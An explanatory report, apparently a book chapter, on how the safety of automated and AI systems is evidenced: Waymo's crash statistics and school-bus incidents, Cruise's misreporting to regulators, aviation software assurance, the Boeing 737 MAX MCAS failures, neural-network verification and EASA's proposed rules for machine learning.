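| How often she agrees with the AI | 91% | 97% |
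| How often she decides correctly | 92% | 96% |

When she sees the AI's reasons, she agrees with it more often, and her decisions are more accurate because she holds up fewer good renewals. But she also lets through twice as many bad ones. A company that reported only agreement or accuracy would count this as a success. It would be right about hay-fever tablets, but for blood thinners the number of bad renewals she lets through matters most.

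Utah has published agreement rates, but these don't show whether the AI's explanations help doctors judge or merely convince them. The state could test this by showing the AI's reasons to a random half of the reviewers and including some renewals known to be wrong, like the planted errors in the bank profile. It should run the test during phase one, while a doctor must still approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

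### Proven performance or an explanation

The best argument for relying on proven performance is that users often can't judge an explanation. Many family doctors are not comfortable examining a retina, so a picture with the suspicious spots circled would not help them much in deciding whether IDx-DR was right. They can use the results of an independently graded trial in settings like their own. Medicine already works partly this way. For decades, doctors recommended acetaminophen, the first drug on Doctronic's list, on evidence that it relieves pain, without fully understanding how.

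A performance figure applies to the people and conditions of a trial, and knowing how the system works helps predict where the figure will no longer hold. IDx-DR cleared healthy people over 65 more reliably than younger ones. Abràmoff and colleagues could suggest a reason because they knew which signs the system looks for. Younger retinas often have a shiny surface layer that can be mistaken for fatty deposits. A clinic with many young patients can therefore expect more false alarms, and the developers know what to fix.

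An AI that acts alone on something as serious as a blood thinner needs evidence of its performance first, because even a perfect explanation of each renewal would not show how often the AI makes a wrong one. Explanations can then help individual patients with their own cases, which average results can't. The most useful explanation would be a short list of the facts the AI relied on. Before renewing apixaban, it could show the patient that its decision assumes she takes no other medicines, has no operation planned and last had her kidneys tested in March. If she started taking ibuprofen last week, she could spot the mistake without understanding the model.

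## Driverless cars

Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for each road death, so a trial the size of IDx-DR's can't show how often a driverless car kills someone. The IDx-DR trial could show how often the system misses eye disease because 198 of its 900 patients had it. For driverless cars, most of the evidence has to come from public roads after launch, where pedestrians and other drivers share the risk without having agreed to it.

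### Who responds when the system fails

The automation levels for cars differ mainly in who has to respond when the system can't handle a situation. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, describes the relevant levels. At Level 2, drivers must always watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, they can stop watching in specified conditions but must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision under certain conditions, so it must handle its own failures in those conditions. Level 5 would cover all conditions and does not yet exist.

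Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. A driverless car can often deal with a problem by stopping, but that is not always safe. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections.

The cars can also signal remote staff for help. Waymo says these workers give the car extra information in unusual situations. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that they occasionally take the controls. A car can therefore qualify as Level 4 and still depend on remote staff.

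### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

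A good fleet would probably fail the test of driving 275 million miles without causing a death. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet that was 20% safer would have only a 9% chance of causing none.

A fairer test allows some deaths and compares the two rates. Suppose human drivers would cause m deaths over the distance the fleet has driven. Chance makes such a count vary by about √m, so for 95% confidence the fleet needs at least 1.645 × √m fewer deaths. If its true rate is lower by a fraction d, it will have about d × m fewer. The distance is long enough when

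d × m > 1.645 × √m, which rearranges to m > 2.7 / d².

| Fleet's true death rate | Deaths human drivers would cause | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% below the human rate | 68 | 6.2 billion |
| 50% below | 11 | 1 billion |
| 80% below | 4 | 0.4 billion |

At these distances, the fleet still has only about a 50% chance of passing. The formula is rough for counts as small as the last one. It treats the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because people drive billions of miles in the same cities. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that Waymo would need around 2 billion miles for a clear comparison.

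### Why software updates weaken the count

These calculations assume that the fleet stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point, from an email discussion among safety engineers, that the inference depends on "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo updates its software often. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update.

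A reset would make it nearly impossible to judge deaths by mileage. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a safety feature, and that splitting the mileage by version would weaken the statistics. It also tests each new release before using it. Pooling is a fair way to judge whether the service has been safe so far, but it is weaker evidence about future software.

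The problem is less serious for injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a defect in software that Waymo released between August 20 and November 5, 2025. The fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in those eleven weeks. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 80 injury crashes over that distance, enough to reveal a large change in the injury rate. The expected number of deaths with human drivers would have been about 0.25.

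### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company itself compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

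| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, and the intervals from the counts. The intervals account only for chance variation, not for error from a badly chosen benchmark.

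The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

The method comes from peer-reviewed research by Waymo, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). IIHS has since made an independent comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's figure.

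Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

IIHS could do this only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS also found 10 reportable crashes by Zoox, a rival, but nobody can say whether that number is high or low without knowing how far Zoox's cars had driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can cover only operators that publish their mileage. Waymo's record is therefore no evidence that other companies' cars are safe.

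### The dispute over the human benchmark

Zipper interviewed several researchers who were not convinced. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo's cars mostly use streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, while people also drive on faster roads. This objection is weaker against Waymo's benchmark, which excludes freeways and uses local crash rates, than it would be against the national average. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data don't include it, although crashes are more common late at night.

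Koopman pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with nobody in the car, so there are fewer people to injure. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper in The Argument by a writer whose wife works at Google, counters that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in deployments is about the same as the reduction in injuries.

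Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human injury rate upward, because people never report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. The exact figure is uncertain, but an error in the adjustment could not account for a reduction this large.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* questions comparisons with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. A rider choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo compares its cars with an always-attentive driver when it tests how well they avoid collisions, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

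Comparisons with professional drivers are also disputed. Miller (2026) quotes an Impact NYC report claiming that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's for-hire cars. Miller says this is wrong. On Waymo's current figures, the claim could be true only if for-hire drivers went more than 90 million miles between such crashes.

Liu's broadest complaint was that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that Waymo controls what it releases. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage for download, and the IIHS study has since addressed part of the complaint. Timothy Lee, a journalist who reviews Waymo's crash reports, told The Argument that he couldn't think of anything obvious missing from the crash statistics, but he agreed that outside analysis would be more credible.

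### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost match the RAND figure, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him. It isn't clear that a Waymo contributed to either death.

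Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by the number of deaths and got about 64 million miles per death. American drivers average about 80 million, so Waymo looked worse.

The Argument found that Raifman's comparison used total miles per death for people but each vehicle's miles per fatal crash for Waymo. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles, then collide and kill one person, the first method gives 200,000 miles and the second gives 100,000. The Argument calculates that human-driven vehicles average about 56 million miles per fatal crash by the second method, which makes Waymo slightly better. Koopman instead divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles.

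There have been too few deaths for any of these results to be reliable. One more fatal crash would have cut Waymo's figure from 64 million miles to 42 million, well below the figure for human drivers. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone, and groups them with serious injuries.

Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries than the average driver on the streets where they operate. They probably cause fewer deaths too, since crashes that kill people have much in common with crashes that seriously injure them. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths. For instance, Liu suggests that robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash more deadly, although Waymo requires its passengers to wear them.

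### Waymo's safety case

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its crash record, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. The main claim of the safety case is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this claim down by type of hazard and sets criteria that new software or hardware must meet. It checks the vehicle's design, its driving and the way the company runs the service. Crash data collected after launch show whether this process has worked.

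Some of the evidence about deaths comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

That evidence is useful because it can be collected before anyone dies. But people caused all the crashes in the sample, and a driverless car may make mistakes that people rarely make. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles crash or disengage are routine for a human driver. A safety case has to cover those situations too. A parent can't learn from a public outline of Waymo's process which tests the August 2025 software had to pass around school buses.

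### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm when children are getting on or off, and drivers must stop. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the arm had retracted. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, given how many miles Waymo was driving.

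Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded at least 19 violations by Waymo vehicles by December, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software in November and in December recalled the affected version, which was in 3,067 vehicles. The violations continued, and by late January Austin had counted 23 and Atlanta nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

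One of the later cases involved a person's mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules. Checking with a person was supposed to make the car safer, but here it led a car that had correctly stopped to pass the bus illegally. If the car had waited for the bus to leave, regardless of the worker's answer, the passenger would have lost about a minute.

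Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). He may be right about human drivers, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. To show this, Waymo would need to compare the share of stopped buses its cars pass with the share human drivers pass.

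Waymo's crash rates could not have revealed the problem, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not affect them. Even if a car had seriously injured a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and its reduction in serious crashes would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the company refused, and asks what evidence of law-breaking should make an operator suspend service. Waymo could reasonably answer that people would have driven many of those trips instead, with more crashes on average. But as Koopman notes, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, which would have protected the children without stopping the service.

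Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Audacy. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

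NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That supports Waymo's claim about reaction time, but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA's questions include how the car is meant to behave in school zones at drop-off time.

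### Cruise

Waymo's figures depend on honest reporting, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, has shown what can happen without it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then moved another 20 feet to the curb, dragging her beneath it. Zipper writes that a human driver would probably have stayed put. The pedestrian survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

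California regulators concluded that Cruise had been less than truthful about what had happened, and fined it. The Argument says the company lied to the regulators. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

Regulators most needed to know that the robotaxi had moved after the impact. Another driver had caused the first collision, so an official who knew only about that might have thought Cruise was not at fault. But the robotaxi itself did the dragging, and any car with the same software might do the same. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but it can be disastrous when someone is under the car.

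Winfield and colleagues' definition of transparency requires information to be honest. Even if a car records every movement, the public may not learn what it did if its maker controls who sees the record. Investigators need direct access to the original video and logs, because a company that fears losing its business has a strong reason to describe a crash selectively.

### What companies have to report

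Since 2014, California has required reports from companies testing self-driving cars. Since 2021, companies have also had to report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA. NHTSA's rules originally covered even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. In 2025, NHTSA brought its damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for human drivers, which should make comparisons easier.

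Federal rules still don't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, or whether a human was supervising at the time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require mileage from every company and to record injuries using the same scale as other federal crash databases. Waymo supports better reporting. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation was stalled in Congress in July 2026, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

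The public knows even less about remote staff. In January 2026 Zipper said they were largely unregulated and that the full extent of their interventions was unknown. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't claim its car is safe without disclosing how much help the car gets from people. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. Such an audit can confirm that a company's procedures are sound without showing how often its workers give a wrong answer. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use these workers.

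Besides crash reports, regulators could ask for the miles driven by each software version, the number of traffic violations that caused no crash, and the number of questions that cars send to remote staff, with the share answered wrongly. Measuring that share would require someone to check a sample of the answers against the car's video. In the Austin case, the video would have shown that the stop arms were still extended.

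## Automation and AI in aircraft

Unlike Waymo, an aircraft maker has to produce its safety evidence before its planes carry passengers, and regulators require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. Flying has become very safe under this system, but it depends on engineers correctly judging the potential harm at the start. Boeing misjudged the potential harm from one function of its 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

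### From severity to a failure rate

Engineers list the ways an aircraft system could fail and classify each failure by its effect. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart use much the same classes.

| Class | Effect on the flight | Highest tolerable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D |
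| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one per billion hours.

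Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours before they retire, for a total of 300 million hours. At the limit, each kind of catastrophic failure would have about a 26% chance of happening at least once in the fleet's life. Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

### What each software level adds

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a sensor wears out. Software instead fails when a flight reaches conditions that expose a design mistake, and nobody knows how many such mistakes remain. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, therefore gives software a level instead of a failure rate. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how many of them need checking by someone other than the author.

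| Level | Objectives | With an independent check | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | Tests against the high-level requirements |
| C | 62 | 5 | A detailed design, reviews of the code, and tests that run every statement |
| B | 69 | 18 | Tests that take every decision in the code both ways |
| A | 71 | 30 | Tests that show each condition in a decision affecting the result by itself |

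Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives.

An example shows how the requirements in the last column differ. A program should sound a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". A single test with the aircraft low and the gear up runs every statement, which satisfies Level C, and the warning sounds correctly. For Level B, the tester can add a case with the aircraft high and the gear down, and the warning correctly stays silent. Level A requires cases in which only one of the two conditions is true. When the tester tries the aircraft low with its gear down, the warning sounds even though the gear is already down, which reveals the mistake.

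These tests check the program against its requirements, so they can't show that the requirements are right. A pilot who abandons a landing and climbs away may raise the gear while still low. If the requirements don't account for this, the program can pass every test at Level A and still sound a distracting alarm.

### Why testing can't establish one in a billion

By the 3/n rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show that the rate is below one per billion hours. One test unit running day and night would take more than 340,000 years, and a thousand units would take more than 300 years. As with Waymo's cars, a major software update would restart the count.

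Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to fix each fault that testing reveals, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. They found that this method still needs far too much testing, because the few faults that matter at a failure rate of one in a billion hardly ever appear in a test and so provide almost no data to plot.

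Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the target. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a mistake that both teams made, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times too often.

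Butler and Finelli argued that measuring such a small overlap would take the billions of hours of testing that the method is supposed to avoid. An experiment in the 1980s also suggested that the overlap could be large. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program from one specification and ran a million tests on them. In 1,255 of the tests, two or more versions failed, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

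In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a person can reasonably believe after a long run without failures. If she starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t hours of failure-free operation, the chance of another s hours without a failure is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a particular failure, a system has a 99% chance of avoiding that failure on a ten-hour flight, but only a 50% chance of avoiding it over the next 1,000 hours. Being 95% confident that a whole fleet will fly its 300 million hours without the failure requires 5.7 billion hours of failure-free testing.

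Less testing would be needed if there were strong reasons to trust the software beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered reasons such as careful development, mathematical proof, diverse versions and experience with similar products. They found that each helps, but none supports a claim that the chance of failure is anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Anyone who claims that figure after a few thousand hours of testing must have been almost as confident in it before the tests began.

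### What engineers rely on instead

Engineers mainly try to design aircraft so that no single program has to be that reliable. Airbus and Boeing aircraft have several flight-control computers, often with different processors or software, and simpler control modes for when the main ones fail. Engineers calculate how often the whole system will fail because of hardware from the measured failure rates of its parts, but they rely on the DO-178C process for software.

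That process removes many mistakes, but it does not produce a failure rate. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Perth pitched up and climbed by itself. Australian investigators found that certified software had used data from a motion sensor that had failed years earlier. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and landed safely. The wider system, including the crew, made up for a fault that the development process had missed.

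Service experience also helps, but it isn't available when the first passengers fly. If a fleet flies 300 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate below 1 in 100 million per hour. That is excellent, but the limit is still ten times the target of one in a billion. The case that software meets the target therefore rests largely on engineering judgement about the severity of failures, their shared causes and how pilots will respond.

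### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, when the nose points steeply upward relative to the airflow, the engines produce extra lift, which makes the control column easier to pull than regulations allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. If a sensor registered a high angle of attack while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

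MCAS was conventional automation, with rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. In both crashes it treated a false reading as true and responded much as Boeing had designed it to.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

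#### How Boeing classified the hazard

Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and classed the effect in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser (a tail surface moving without a command) and respond within about four seconds, using a procedure they had memorised. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving only the stabiliser. On a real flight, a faulty sensor also shakes the control column and produces warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so the Lion Air crew had several problems to diagnose at once.

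MCAS also became more powerful during development. In the original design it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and removed the g-force condition, which had been a second, independent check on the angle-of-attack sensor. The new version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and act again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it. Boeing kept the hazard classification of "major" after these changes.

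The failure's classification determined how rare false activations had to be. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about ten false activations a year at the limit for a major failure, but only one in about 950 years at the limit for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic classification would also have ruled out dependence on a single sensor, since no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

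#### What pilots and regulators knew

In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to approve leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that pilots were very unlikely to encounter it in normal flying. The FAA group that dealt with manuals and training agreed, without knowing how far MCAS's authority had grown. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

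Boeing's reasoning was circular. It classified the hazard as only "major" because it assumed pilots would respond correctly, and it reasoned that they didn't need to know about MCAS because the hazard was manageable. But pilots who had never heard of MCAS were less likely to respond correctly.

The House committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about this but did not tell the agency. The FAA had let Boeing's staff approve much of the safety work on its behalf.

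Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor and the missing information in the manuals. They also found faults outside Boeing, such as a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. An international panel of regulators reported that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, so hardly anyone could see what the whole function did.

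In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet, if left uncorrected, could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It sent airlines a warning and relied on pilots to follow the existing procedure while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric controls for the tail, as the procedure required, but couldn't move it by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the power back on, and MCAS activated again.

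The MAX began returning to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls on the column. Pilots train for it in a simulator.

The case is useful for AI because MCAS used no machine learning. An engineer could read the whole system, yet every later check started from a class that was too low. As a result, Boeing had to provide less analysis and could rely on one sensor, and it was easier to argue that pilots needed no explanation. An AI agent that starts in too low a risk tier will get the same light treatment, whether a bank or a government department chose the tier.

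### What mathematicians proved about a collision-avoidance network

Machine learning makes the DO-178C approach harder to apply, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to a requirement, but can't trace any one of a network's thousands of numbers that way. Mathematical proof is another way to check a network.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a set of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. But the networks also had to handle situations between the table's entries, where an error could go unnoticed.

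In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed how to check such a network for every input in a chosen range. Each of its 300 neurons either passes on a positive signal or outputs zero. Once each neuron is assigned one of these two behaviors, the network reduces to linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to try. Reluplex solves the equations while leaving most neurons undecided, and considers a neuron's two behaviors separately only when it has to.

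One rule was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a specified range of distances. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks to which the rule applied follow it. For another rule, they found a counterexample in which one network gave advice it shouldn't have. Ordinary tests could not have proved that the networks follow the first rule, however many were run, and might easily have missed the counterexample.

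The proofs covered ten rules, several of them for a single network, and some checks did not finish in the time allowed. The proofs did not show that a drone following the advice would avoid a collision, which also depends on its sensors, how quickly it turns and what the other aircraft does. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors in their software could undermine a proof. Researchers have since extended such methods to larger networks and to whole encounters between aircraft. But ACAS Xu was an unusually easy case, because each network had five numerical inputs and its designers could write down what a correct answer looked like.

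### Europe's proposed rules for machine learning

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published guidance in March 2024 that limits machine learning to less critical functions. It will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only in parts that need assurance level C or D, and networks that find patterns in unlabelled data only in parts that need level D. Machine learning therefore can't yet perform a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

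In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower level because an independent component backs it up. EASA's guidance doesn't allow this for parts inside a machine-learning component until there is more experience with the technology.

In EASA's scheme, autonomy is separate from safety criticality. A system that only highlights something on a pilot's screen has little autonomy, but it may still be safety-critical if the pilot depends on it.

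| AI level | Who decides and acts | Rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Assistance | The person decides and acts, with help from the AI | Covered by the rules proposed in November 2025 |
| 2 Teaming | The AI may choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time | Covered by the same proposal |
| 3A Advanced automation | The AI has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely | Draft guidance only |
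| 3B Advanced automation | The AI acts with no person involved | Draft guidance only |

The proposed rules would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields, such as air traffic control. EASA reports that it is already applying its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

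#### What evidence a developer would need

The main new requirement is what EASA calls learning assurance. Because a network's behaviour comes from its training, the developer must define in advance the conditions the aircraft will meet and show that the training data were correct and represented those conditions. The developer must also show that the network performs well on data it has not seen. For a camera system that guides landings, for example, the developer might have to specify the runways, weather and light in which the system works, then show that the training images cover all of them, including wet runways at dusk.

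EASA accepts that this evidence may leave gaps, because engineers can't always find out why a network produced a result. A developer can then add a conventional monitor that watches the network's output and switches to a traditional backup when something looks wrong. This arrangement resembles the shopping agent's separate payment program.

The right explanation depends on the audience, as in IEEE 7001, and pilots need one they can understand in the time available. The 737 MAX crews had no explanation. A message that MCAS was moving the tail because of one sensor's reading might have helped them more than a complete technical record.

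EASA also won't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in flight. It explained in a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers must train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. This prevents a system from changing during its evaluation, which Doctronic's can do. Developers must also monitor performance in service against thresholds they set beforehand.

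The limit on criticality works only if failures are classified correctly. Boeing classed a false MCAS activation as major, which corresponds to level C, and EASA's 2024 guidance would accept a trained network at that level. A machine-learning version of MCAS with the same mistaken classification could therefore have been allowed. EASA requires a safety assessment of every AI-based system, but Boeing made its mistake under rules that also required one. An independent assessor would have to challenge the assumptions about how pilots respond, preferably by watching ordinary airline crews deal with the failure and all the warnings it triggers.

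#### Objections from pilots

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, a position that would make Level 2 unacceptable. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical situations, and it considers "black box" systems unsuitable.

According to EASA, the person keeps full oversight of a Level 2 system and can override it at any time. The Lion Air captain could also override MCAS, and did so more than 20 times, so the existence of an override is weak evidence that a person can keep control. EASA (2026) itself wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

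On the other hand, the association's position would rule out some systems that could save lives. An automatic system may be the only thing able to act if a collision is seconds away or the pilot has lost consciousness. The association also holds black boxes to a stricter standard than people apply to pilots. Nobody can fully inspect a pilot's reasoning either, and regulators license pilots largely on their performance in training and examinations.

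The dispute may not become urgent soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects to approve the first Level 3B systems in 2050.

### The industry standard

Companies also need an agreed method for meeting the rules, like the one DO-178C provides for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a study of why existing standards could not be relied on for AI.

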